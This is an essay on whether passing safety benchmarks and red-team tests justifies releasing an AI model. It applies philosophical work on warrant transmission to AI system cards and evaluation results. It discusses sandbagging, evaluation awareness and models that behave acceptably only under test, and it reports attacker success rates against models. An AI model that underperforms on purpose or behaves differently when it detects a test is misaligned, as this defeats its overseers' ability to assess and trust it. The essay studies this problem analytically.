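# Can passing a benchmark warrant the conclusion that an AI system is safe to deploy?

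## What is inferred when a model that passes a test is called safe?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Staff and outside specialists give the new model prompts and tasks, score its responses and publish a summary in a document called a system card. When the results are good enough, the company releases the model and cites them as evidence that the release is acceptably safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight.

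Going from a test score to a release involves an observation, a prediction and a decision. The observation is that the model gave no harmful answer in, say, ten thousand test sessions. The prediction is that it will behave acceptably next month, for people nobody has screened. The decision to release it also depends on how much risk somebody is willing to accept. Whether passing the test gives a real reason for the prediction is a question for epistemology (the study of justified belief) and statistics as much as for engineering.

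### Three kinds of test

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes one used to test its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. It contains 600 single requests about elections, of which 300 are harmful (such as requests to spread false information about how to vote) and 300 are legitimate. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. This is a clean result, meaning that the test found no harmful output. Because the inputs are fixed, the developer can compare each new model with earlier ones, but running the benchmark doesn't involve searching for other requests that would produce harmful output.

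In a red-team test, a person or program plays an attacker who searches for failures and changes tactics when an approach doesn't work. Anthropic's second election test partly resembled this. Another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Haiku 5.5 to break the rules. Haiku responded appropriately throughout in 99% of conversations through the API (the direct access that software developers use) and in 98% on the claude.ai website. The same model had no failures on the benchmark for the same subject, but a small failure rate against a persistent user. Attackers can be far more specialised. One automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, trained against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts worked against Haiku 5.5, whereas 58% of its attempts on coding tasks had worked against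 the older Haiku 4.5.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a model could do for someone who meant harm, whether or not it would normally agree to help. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can out of the model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, testers worked partly with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A low score on this kind of evaluation is reassuring because it means the model tried the task and could not do it.

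None of this settles what counts as a pass. Anthropic gave its larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, 61 cyber-related requests that violate its usage policy, ten times each, and the model refused 81.0% of the time. Anthropic still released the model, with safeguards that the test had left out. Kaur adds that a harm rate (the share of outputs that a given scoring rule counts as harmful) depends on the test as well as the model, including how the testers elicit the behaviour, how they score it, which attacker they assume and how they sample, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

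### What "safe to deploy" claims

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It offers direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. Nobody can say whether "the model" is safe to deploy without specifying which configuration, for which users and behind which safeguards.

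The safety of a deployed system can depend heavily on the safeguards around the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, while organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards can apply to a verification programme. A user with a cybersecurity task may therefore get an answer from a different model than the one named on the system card.

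A safety claim also holds only for a period. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", saying that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The claim must also specify how much risk the developer tolerates, since releasing a model doesn't imply that nothing will go wrong. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic puts the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1, with safeguards in place, at "low, but still not negligible".

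Once someone states a claim explicitly, others can check whether the test supports it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose three questions: what is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? Their worked example is about capability, but they intend the method for claims about risk too. GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim some developers have based on it, that the model has graduate-level scientific reasoning.

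Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, an independent evaluator, among those who tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of access. It wrote that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies, and it did not try to assess the model's alignment, that is, whether the model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic says only that METR's findings are "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. METR's involvement therefore does not certify that the model is safe.

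### One conclusion, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, draws this kind of conclusion. It treats the model as having reached the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and to use them. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce human experts needed to develop new ones.

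The CB-1 half does not depend on passing a test. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model crosses that threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. When the evidence is mixed, Anthropic assumes the worse case and adds safeguards to match. It does the same for Opus 5.5, which is about as capable as the models it has already handled this way.

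The reassuring half is CB-2. As Anthropic summarises it, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Across the evaluations for novel weapons, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2.
2. Expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the line. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature by relying on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed.
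3. A model with these weaknesses cannot substitute for scarce experts.
4. So Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2.
5. With automated filters and restricted access to dual-use biology (research that could serve harm as well as good), Anthropic can release it.

The inference relies heavily on earlier work with Mythos 5.1, where the evidence is decent but mixed. Anthropic had experts rate how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

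In a planning exercise, however, generalists did almost as well as experts. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. If generalists with the model come that close to experts, step 3 looks less secure. But the exercise was small and tested only planning, while CB-2 concerns world-leading experts and actually building a weapon. Anthropic says that it holds its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which seems right.

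Other conclusions depend on this one. Anthropic reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and so has not reached CB-2 either. For Haiku 5.5, which it does not count as a frontier model, it ran only automated tests in this area, with no human experts, and again argued by comparison with stronger models. Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which does not fit the argument neatly. Anthropic responds that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

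### E, P and Q

Under the details of any such case lies a pattern of three statements. In the plainest case, where the testers are looking for bad behaviour, they are:

- **E**: the model produced no harmful output in the test.
- **P**: the model will behave acceptably in deployment.
- **Q**: the model is not one that behaves acceptably only under test.

The step from E to P is inductive, so E can be true and P false however good the test is. Kaur lists three requirements for this step. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and good behaviour on the test items must carry over to other inputs, so that a pass reflects more than the model having learned to pass the test.

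If a model behaves acceptably in deployment (P), then it does not behave acceptably *only* under test (Q). This step is deductive, so Q cannot be false if P is true. But Q is much weaker than P, because a model that misbehaves both in the test and outside it also satisfies Q.

Philosophers have studied this form of argument using simpler examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives Crispin Wright's example of Jones, who has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools (E). He has therefore absorbed a lethal dose (P), and so he will shortly die (Q). Here the argument passes support from P to Q, so evidence that Jones absorbed a lethal dose is also evidence that he will die. Some arguments don't pass support on in this way even though their last step is valid, and philosophers call this transmission failure.

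For capability tests, the pattern changes slightly. E becomes "the model performed weakly at the dangerous task", P becomes "it will be of little help to a weapons-maker", and Q becomes "it is not a model that performs weakly only under test". Developers worry about whether Q holds in both forms. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also argues there that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It gives four reasons, one of which is the results of its alignment assessment. The other three come from experience with earlier models and from what it knows about training.

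Epistemologists and safety engineers often use the word "warrant" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all epistemologists in this debate use it to mean some kind of justification, or good reason to believe a claim. Safety engineers often follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used it to mean the rule that licenses a step in an argument. Step 3 above, that a model with these weaknesses cannot substitute for scarce experts, is a warrant in Toulmin's sense. An argument can have a warrant of this kind and still leave its conclusion unjustified, because someone can state a rule clearly without good reason to believe it. This report uses the word in the epistemologists' sense when it asks whether passing a benchmark can warrant a conclusion about safety.

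### How far a pass moves a belief

Justification comes in degrees, and for the step from E to P probability theory offers a way to count them. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was. (Kaur uses the same rule with the odds turned over, on elevated risk, so that a reassuring result there has a ratio below 1.)

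A hypothetical model may be safe (P is true), openly unsafe, or acceptable in its behavior only when tested. A safe model sometimes fails the test, for example because the scoring rule is too strict. An openly unsafe model usually fails. A model that behaves acceptably only when tested is certain to pass.

| Possibility | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Passes among 1,000 such models |
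|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 855 |
| Openly unsafe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Acceptable only under test | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

Before the test, the odds on P are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1. The chance of a pass is 0.95 if P is true and 0.19 if P is false, because 19 of the 100 models in the two lower rows pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.19, which is 5. Multiplying the initial odds by 5 gives 45 to 1, a probability of about 0.978. Counting the models gives the same answer, since 855 of the 874 that pass are safe.

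Given these numbers, the pass raises the probability of P from 0.90 to about 0.978, but this doesn't settle whether to release the model. A remaining chance of roughly 1 in 46 that the model will misbehave might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a rude reply to a customer, but it is plainly too high if the worst outcome is an epidemic. Bayes' rule doesn't account for how bad the harm would be, or for what people lose if the model isn't released.

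Anthropic's releases of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are an example of this judgement. Anthropic treated both models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, yet released them with different safeguards. Opus 5.5 got the broader set, which also limits access to biology research with legitimate uses. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in its abilities with novel weapons, and gave it the narrower set.

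## When does an inference transmit warrant from premise to conclusion?

The table of hypothetical models was based on the assumption that 1 in 100 behaves acceptably only under test. Anyone who uses such a figure needs a reason for it, and a developer might hope to get that reason from the test by arguing that the model passed (E), so it will behave acceptably in deployment (P), so it is not a model that behaves acceptably only under test (Q). Both steps look reasonable, but the argument seems to reach Q too easily, because a model of the kind Q rules out would also have passed.

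Philosophers have argued about inferences like this since at least 1985, mostly using examples about zoo animals, identical twins and the philosopher G. E. Moore's hand. According to PhilPapers' *transmission of warrant*, a summary page in a research index, some hold that every deductive inference transmits warrant. Those who think some inferences fail to do so largely disagree about which ones and why.

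### Closure and transmission

An inference transmits warrant when the conclusion is justified at least partly because the premise is. Closure is the related principle that someone who has good reason to believe a premise, and knows what follows from it, also has good reason to believe what follows. It doesn't specify where the reason for the conclusion comes from. Chris Tucker's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with two pigs. If Albert is a pig and Brutus belongs to the same species, then Brutus is a pig. But if the two animals are unrelated, Brutus is a pig because of his parents, not because Albert is one.

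The philosophers Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, propose three conditions. They think each is necessary for transmission and that together they are enough:

1. E warrants P, and the person knows that P entails Q.
2. Q gains a warrant. It may have had none before, or it may gain a further one that would have been enough by itself, or its existing warrant may become stronger.
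3. The gain depends on the argument. If E had not warranted P, or if the person had not known that P entails Q, Q would not have gained this warrant.

The argument about Jones and his toadstool risotto meets all three conditions, and it gives a reason to expect his death to someone who had none before. Moretti and Piazza check the third condition by changing the background. If this variety of toadstool contained little poison, the meal would no longer be evidence of a lethal dose. If Jones's body reacted extraordinarily slowly, a lethal dose would no longer mean a prompt death. Either change removes the reason to expect him to die soon, so that reason came through the argument.

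The second condition is broad because an argument can help without making anyone more confident. For example, a passenger on her way to Edinburgh sees the station sign at Newcastle, which gives her reason to think she is not in Edinburgh yet. Five minutes later, the ticket inspector tells her that the train has not reached Scotland. She may be no more confident than before. But if she then reads that hooligans have been swapping station signs, the inspector's word still gives her reason to think she is not in Edinburgh.

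Moretti and Piazza also describe someone who read Andrea's obituary yesterday and reasonably concluded that she would not spend her holiday in Mexico. Today he meets Andrea in town, and she says she won't leave Europe this year. Seeing her alive removes his old reason for the conclusion, and her statement gives him a new one, which may well be weaker.

Developers are usually in the passenger's position, because they have some reason to trust a model before they test it. So it is worth asking whether any given test would still support Q if those earlier reasons no longer held.

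### The same argument with different evidence

In Crispin Wright's example of transmission failure, Jessica and Jocelyn are twins whom nobody can tell apart. A neighbour who knows this meets a girl who looks just like Jessica (E). He concludes that she is Jessica (P) and infers from this that she is not Jocelyn (Q).

Suppose the neighbour has a separate reason to rule out Jocelyn, such as a postcard she sent from abroad this morning. Then the girl's looks are good evidence that she is Jessica, but his reason for ruling out Jocelyn is the postcard, which he had before he looked at the girl. Without the postcard, the girl's looks fit Jocelyn as well as they fit Jessica, so they don't justify believing P, that she is Jessica. In both cases, the argument gives him no reason to believe Q.

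This case shows how transmission can fail while closure holds. The neighbour has reason to believe both P and Q with the postcard and neither without it. Closure would fail only if he had a reason to believe P but none to believe Q, and he is never in that position.

If the girl instead shows a passport in Jessica's name, the warrant transmits, even though the premise, the conclusion and the logical step between them are the same as before. A passport can distinguish the twins, so it supports P for someone who had no prior view about Jocelyn, and he can then infer that the girl isn't her. Whether an argument transmits warrant therefore depends on the evidence for its premise, not only on the step from P to Q.

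Fred Dretske's zebra example shows the role of background information. Visitors to a zoo see animals that look like zebras and conclude that they are zebras, and so that they are not mules cleverly disguised as zebras. Looking can't rule out a disguise good enough to fool anyone who looks. Most visitors do have reason to rule it out, but that reason comes from background information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Duncan Pritchard points out that painting mules would take a zoo a lot of time and money, bring it little benefit and be fairly easy to expose.

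In *Replies Part IV*, Wright notes that the difficulty disappears if the visitors rely on a laboratory analysis of the animals' DNA. He adds that even the animals' looks can be enough, given different background information. Suppose that this zoo often commits such frauds, but its owner is fond of horses and their relatives and never allows frauds involving them. Wright says that a perfect zebra-like appearance is then strong evidence against a disguised mule, and the warrant transmits. But anyone who knows the owner's tastes could rule out painted mules before seeing the animals, so the example is less clear-cut than he suggests. He is still right that whether warrant transmits depends on what else a person knows.

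Some philosophers, including Tucker (2010) in *When Transmission Fails* and Nicholas Silins, defend the zebra argument. They point out that someone who infers Q from P believes Q because of P, and that P guarantees Q. If the belief in P is justified, it is hard to see what more the belief in Q could need, even if the animals' looks are not themselves evidence against a disguise. Wright's side can reply that the looks justified P only because the visitor already had reason to dismiss the disguise, and much of the dispute is about whether P's justification does depend on that prior reason.

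### When the evidence relies on the conclusion

Evidence often supports a claim only given certain background information. A boiling kettle is good evidence that its contents are at about 100°C for someone who knows that they are water and that the kettle is near sea level. It is not good evidence of that temperature on a high mountain, or if the kettle contains sulphuric acid. Wright calls this information-dependence. It is a problem only when the background information a person needs includes the conclusion itself. The person must then already have had reason to accept the conclusion, and cannot have got that reason from the argument.

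Wright rejects the view that such arguments simply use their conclusion as an unstated premise, though James Pryor suggested something close to this as the best reading of Wright. A zoo visitor presumably takes for granted something quite general, for instance that zoo pens rarely contain disguised animals. The specific claim that these animals are not painted mules is therefore not a hidden premise, yet the argument still doesn't transmit warrant to it.

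Wright also uses an example of Pryor's about a parked car. A driver intends to walk to Lot 15, where she left her car, and drive away. One could infer that she will probably do so, and from this that nobody has stolen the car. In a quiet town she needn't consider theft before making her plan, but even there the plan is no evidence that the car is still in the lot.

Wright's own diagnosis starts with what he calls a cognitive project, a question together with a method for answering it. Every project has authenticity-conditions, meaning conditions that a person cannot doubt without also doubting the method or the significance of its result, whatever that result is. In his example, someone works out the capacity of a garden water tank by measuring its sides and multiplying. The tape must be correctly marked and must not stretch between measurements, the sides must be roughly rectangular, and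 the measurer's hand must be steady.

The measurements can reveal a problem, for example if the same edge gives a different length each time. Several matching readings of one edge also suggest that the tape isn't stretching, though only if the edge isn't changing length, which is another condition. But no run of readings can justify more confidence that all the conditions hold at once. Wright concludes that the method can't provide warrant for some authenticity-conditions. When a result entails one of these, the warrant for the result doesn't transmit to that condition.

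An inference can strengthen the warrant for a conclusion even when trusting the premise depends on earlier evidence for that conclusion. Wright imagines being told that a small flock of sheep has fewer than thirty animals, then counting twenty-eight while they move around. He could not have trusted his count enough to conclude that there were fewer than thirty without the tip, but given the tip he may reasonably treat the count as confirmation, so the two pieces of evidence support each other.

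If that is right, evidence that relies on a conclusion can sometimes strengthen the case for it, even though it could not be the first reason to believe it. Moretti and Piazza find the sheep example unconvincing, because a count of such a restless flock may be too poor to justify believing in any exact number, with or without the tip. They reach the same view through a probabilistic example of their own, and so object that Wright's condition for failure is too simple. When the condition is met, an inference cannot provide a first reason for its conclusion or a further independent one, but it can sometimes provide a stronger one.

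### When the evidence goes straight to the conclusion

Wright's football example fails for a different reason. Jones has just kicked the ball between the white posts (E), so he has scored a goal (P), so a game of football is taking place (Q). A spectator doesn't need to know that a game is taking place for the kick to count as evidence. The kick is already evidence of a game, whether or not Jones scored.

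If the spectator had noticed the assistant referee's flag go up for offside, she would no longer have had reason to think that Jones had scored, but she would have had as much reason as before to think that she was watching a game. The inference therefore fails the third of Moretti and Piazza's conditions, because Q would have gained its warrant even if E had not warranted P. Philosophers call this indirectness, since the argument reaches Q through the claim that Jones scored, which it does not need.

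A benchmark can produce the same kind of detour. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test. Somebody might infer that it will behave acceptably in deployment and then, since some users will send it harmful requests, that it can respond safely to at least one. The 300 responses strongly support that last claim directly, without the prediction about deployment. Reports of the model misbehaving in use would undermine the prediction but not the claim that it can respond safely to at least one harmful request.

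Unlike the modest claim, Q (that the model's acceptable behavior isn't limited to tests) gets no direct support from safe responses in a test. So if the argument from E through P to Q fails, the likely cause is information-dependence. Whether that applies depends on an older disagreement about what else must be justified before evidence can support a claim.

### Moore's hand

Moore claimed he could prove that a world exists outside the mind. He argued that here is a hand, a hand is a material object, and so there is a material world. Philosophers have widely scorned the proof, even though, as Tucker observes, it avoids the usual faults. Perception seems to justify its premise well, and its conclusion follows from the premises but is not among them.

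Wright's explanation makes him a conservative in this debate's sense of the term. He thinks that the experience of seeing a hand supports "here is a hand" only for people who have independent warrant for accepting that there is a material world. The proof is then another case of information-dependence. He also thinks that people have what he calls an entitlement to trust, without investigation, that the material world exists, so he doesn't conclude that nobody knows whether they have hands. He compares this entitlement to a moral right, which a person can have without knowing about it or being able to defend it. Much of the criticism of Wright's position has focused on this notion of entitlement.

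Pryor defends the opposing view, dogmatism, which holds that the experience of seeing a hand gives a person some justification for believing that a hand is there, without help from any other belief. Later evidence, such as evidence that she is hallucinating, can defeat this justification. But unless she has a reason to suspect that she is hallucinating, she doesn't need a prior reason to rule it out. Pryor therefore thinks that Moore's proof does transmit warrant. Its weakness, in his view, is that it cannot persuade the people it was meant for, because somebody who doubts that there is a material world will also distrust what his eyes seem to show him.

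Annalisa Coliva takes a position between the two. She agrees with Pryor that perception can justify beliefs without any prior justification for accepting a material world, but unlike him, she holds that the perceiver must assume there is one. The assumption needs no justification, but because the perceiver has to make it first, Moore's proof still doesn't transmit warrant to its conclusion.

Wright objects that results that rest on an arbitrary assumption are only conditionally credible. As he reads Coliva, she would answer that this assumption isn't arbitrary, because making it is part of what rational enquiry is. On this view, asking what justifies it would be like asking what justifies playing chess on 64 squares. Wright doubts this because the sceptic's question doesn't sound like a simple misunderstanding, as it would if this view were right.

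Wright admits that conservatism has its own problem. If every method needs prior reason to believe that its conditions hold, that reason has to come from another method, which has conditions of its own. Unless the demand stops somewhere, nobody is justified in believing anything. Dogmatism avoids this problem, and it also fits the way people credit small children with knowledge. A child who points at a zebra can know what it is without ever having thought about painted mules.

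Wright suggests that the two sides may partly be discussing different things. Dogmatism is plausible about *having* warrant, as the child does, but much less plausible about *claiming* it. An adult who announces that the animals are zebras can expect to be asked whether he is assuming they aren't disguised mules, and he can't say he has no view about that and still stand by his claim. The distinction matters for AI tests because a developer who publishes a system card is making a claim and inviting others to rely on it.

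### Justifying a conclusion and settling a doubt

Pryor's defence of Moore relies on a distinction between justifying a conclusion and resolving someone's doubt about it. Tucker illustrates this with a man who has been out of touch for years and doubts that Obama is president. The man learns that both CNN and the *New York Times* say he is, and reasonably changes his mind, so the argument has resolved his doubt. If his cousin distrusts both outlets, the same argument won't convince her until someone addresses that distrust, but that doesn't mean the man was wrong to be convinced.

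Tucker points out that Wright and others assumed in their earlier work that an argument that can't resolve doubt about its conclusion can't justify the conclusion either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement today that resolving doubt and justifying a conclusion are different abilities, because the power to resolve doubt varies with the audience. Wright has come to agree, noting that a strong enough doubt about the conclusion can make it rational to distrust almost any argument for it. He now asks whether an argument could persuade somebody who is open-minded about the conclusion, and he accepts that persuading such a person is much the same as giving a first reason to believe it.

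A passing benchmark result may not reassure a regulator who suspects that the model recognises tests and behaves well only in them. The regulator's doubt alone doesn't show that the developer is unjustified in believing the model is safe. But repeating the result won't remove that doubt, so the developer has to address it with a different kind of evidence.

### If knowledge is a matter of reliability

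Wright's account assumes that people can reflect on their evidence and on what it depends on. Externalist theories of knowledge give less weight to such reflection. A simple reliabilist holds that a person knows something if it is true and she came to believe it by a method that generally yields true beliefs, even if she cannot defend the method. Other externalists hold that a belief must be "safe" to count as knowledge. Roughly, a true belief is safe if it would still have been true in any similar situation in which the person formed it in the same way, a sense of the word unrelated to harm.

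Wright argues that theories like these leave little room for transmission failure. If looking at animals in a zoo is a reliable way to identify them, then looking and making a valid deduction is a reliable way to form beliefs about whatever follows, including that the animals are not painted mules. The same goes for safety, because a belief validly deduced from a safe belief is also safe.

He considers an exception in which a birdwatcher identifies willow warblers by their size, colour, movement and location, but uses this method only because he already believes that the bird isn't a chiffchaff, a very similar species. The method works because no chiffchaffs live nearby. If the birdwatcher then infers that the bird isn't a chiffchaff, he hasn't formed a new belief by a reliable method, because he already held that belief. But most people who look at zebras begin with no belief about mules,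 so the exception doesn't apply to them.

Wright takes all this as a problem for externalism because the transmission failures seem obvious. One could as easily take it as a reason to doubt that they are failures. Martin Smith and Marc Alspector-Kelly try to preserve the failures without Wright's framework. Smith explains them in terms of reliability, and Alspector-Kelly in terms of procedures that would return the same answer even if it were false.

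According to simple reliabilism, if passing the benchmark is a reliable sign of acceptable behaviour in deployment, then a true belief in Q that the developer infers from a pass counts as knowledge. But the developer cannot find out from the pass whether the benchmark is reliable in this way, and people deciding on a release need to know whether it is.

### Does a clean result rely on Q?

None of these philosophers was writing about AI tests, so they might not accept the answers drawn here from their views.

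The step from P to Q is obviously valid, so the issue is whether E supports P only for someone with independent reason to accept Q. Two developers might have the same clean result. One has good evidence that her model can't tell a test from ordinary use, but the other doesn't know whether his can, or whether it would behave differently if it could. The second developer is in the same position as the neighbour without the postcard, because as far as he knows, a model that behaves acceptably everywhere and one that does so only under test would both have produced his result.

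How far the comparison holds depends on how seriously the developer has to take the rival explanation. The neighbour knew that Jocelyn existed, whereas hardly any zoo visitor has come across a painted mule. AI models fall somewhere between these cases. Anthropic has conceded that evaluation awareness may be more common in its models than it believes. A model that recognises a test needn't behave any worse outside one, so this concession doesn't show that any model behaves well only when tested. But a careful developer can't dismiss the possibility.

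A conservative would answer that E supports P only for someone who already has independent reason to accept Q, so the developer needs a reason other than the clean result before that result can count. Anthropic's case against severe hidden misalignment partly takes this form, since most of the reasons come from outside the company's alignment assessment. If such reasons are good enough, a clean result can then support P, but it still gives the developer no first or independent reason to accept Q.

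It seems a stretch for a conservative to say instead that developers have an entitlement to trust Q without investigating it. Wright's main examples of entitlement are things that nobody could establish without already relying on them, such as the existence of a material world. Whether a particular model behaves differently under test is an ordinary factual question that people can investigate.

A dogmatist about tests would say that, if the developer has no reason to suspect that Q is false, the clean result immediately supports P and this support transmits to Q. Pryor need not say this, because his view concerns perceptual experience, not tables of scores. As Wright remarks, nobody is this permissive about every kind of evidence. The appeal to children doesn't apply here either, because a company with a safety team can be expected to have considered the possibility that Q is false. Even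 a dogmatist accepts that the clean result would no longer justify believing P if the developer acquired evidence that Q was as likely to be false as true.

On Coliva's position, the developer would assume Q and accept the result on that basis. But Q is hardly part of what rational enquiry is, so Wright's objection about arbitrary assumptions applies fully. The developer could then claim only that the model will behave acceptably in deployment if its acceptable behaviour isn't limited to tests. The developer could honestly print this in a system card, but it is much weaker than P.

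The conservative answer looks strongest for claims that a developer publishes, and it undermines benchmarks less than it may seem to. The neighbour with the postcard learns from the girl's face that she is Jessica. Similarly, a developer with good independent reason to accept Q can learn something about P from a clean result, because an openly unsafe model would probably have failed. As with the passport, some evidence for P may not rely on Q in this way, such as records of how the model has behaved with real users, if the model took those users to be real.

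This literature doesn't fully cover AI testing, because nearly all of it concerns deductive steps such as the one from P to Q, and the step from E to P is inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inductive transmission has received much less attention and refers readers to Tucker's 2010 paper. In his entry for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tucker writes that a good inductive argument transmits only part of its premises' justification, and that it transmits more the more strongly the premises support the conclusion.

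He adds that such an argument can still support its conclusion when one of its premises is unjustified. Somebody who has let go of a pencil a hundred times and seen it fall can still expect it to fall next time, even if one of those observations turns out to be unjustified.

On this view, a developer who has read the logs can be almost certain of E and still have much less justification for P. A larger test with more representative inputs would transmit more of the justification for E to P, but it would not supply the missing reason for Q. If Anthropic's 600 election requests became 60,000, a model that behaved acceptably whenever it was tested would pass those too.

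## What does a pass add when safety was already nearly certain?

A developer may have good reason, unrelated to the test, to accept Q. Perhaps it has released several similar models without serious trouble, or knows enough about how it trained this one to think a hidden problem unlikely. If the new model then passes, the developer can truthfully say that the evidence for its safety is strong, even though almost all of that evidence may have existed before anyone ran the test.

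In the 1962 preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of the word "confirm". A result E confirms a claim P in the sense of firmness when the probability of P given E, written Pr(P | E), is high. It confirms P in the sense of increase in firmness when Pr(P | E) is higher than Pr(P), the probability of P without E.

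A test result can greatly increase the probability of a conclusion and still leave it low. A positive result for a rare disease might raise the probability that a patient has it from 0.1% to 10%, so the patient is still probably healthy. A conclusion can also be very probable even though the test added nothing. If a well-understood model already had a 99.9% probability of being safe, passing an easy test might leave that probability unchanged. "Testing supports the conclusion that the model is safe" could then be true in the sense of firmness, meaning that the conclusion is very probable given the result, but most readers would take it to mean that the testing had made a difference.

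### One ticket in 5,000

*Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* (Moretti, 2012) uses an example to show what new evidence can add to a conclusion that is already safe to believe. In a fair lottery with 5,000 tickets, someone born in 1970 bought one ticket, and people born in other years bought the rest. The winner's passport gives her year of birth as 1980 (E). So she was born in 1980 (P), and therefore she was not born in 1970 (Q).

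Q had a probability of 0.9998 before anybody saw the passport, so the passport can't provide first-time justification, meaning enough reason to believe something when the person lacked enough reason before. It does provide independent justification, because someone who knew nothing about the ticket sales could reach the same conclusion from the passport alone. It also provides strengthening justification, because it makes Q more probable.

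According to Moretti, the passport strengthens the case for Q because it supports P even more strongly than the ticket sales supported Q. P entails Q, so if P's probability ends up above 0.9998, Q's does too. But the passport can raise Q's probability without making P that probable. Suppose that people born in 1980 bought 100 of the tickets, and that 1 passport in 1,000 has the wrong year. Each of those 100 people would almost certainly have a passport with 1980 in it, while the person born in 1970 would have one at most 1 time in 1,000. The chance that Q is false drops from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000 or less, even though passports are wrong more often than 1 time in 5,000. The drop depends on how rarely somebody born in 1970 would have a passport with 1980 in it.

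Evidence can also strengthen a conclusion without being an independent reason for it. Moretti and Piazza imagine a blindfolded person drawing from a box of 9 black, 7 red and 4 white balls, in which only 5 red balls and 1 white ball are heavy. She draws a heavy ball, infers that it is red, and so that it is black or red (Q). The probability of Q rises from 0.80 to about 0.83. If she had drawn from a different box, with 9 black, 1 red and 10 white balls, of which the red ball and 5 white ones are heavy, Q would have started at 0.50, and drawing a heavy ball would have lowered it to about 0.17. The ball's weight is a reason to believe Q only because she already knew that she had a box in which Q was likely.

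### Okasha, Chandler and Moretti

Several philosophers have tried to use probabilities to define when support for P fails to carry over to Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* compares three of these attempts, all of which equate a claim's degree of justification with how confident a rational person would be in it.

Samir Okasha's model, from 2004, has three conditions:

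- Pr(P | E and Q) > Pr(P | Q). For someone who takes Q as given, E makes P more probable.
- Pr(P | E) ≤ Pr(P). For someone who doesn't, E makes P no more probable.
- P entails Q.

It follows that Pr(Q | E) ≤ Pr(Q), so E doesn't support Q. Because P entails Q, the probability of P equals the probability of Q times the probability of P given Q. If learning E makes P more probable given Q, but doesn't make P more probable overall, then it must make Q less probable.

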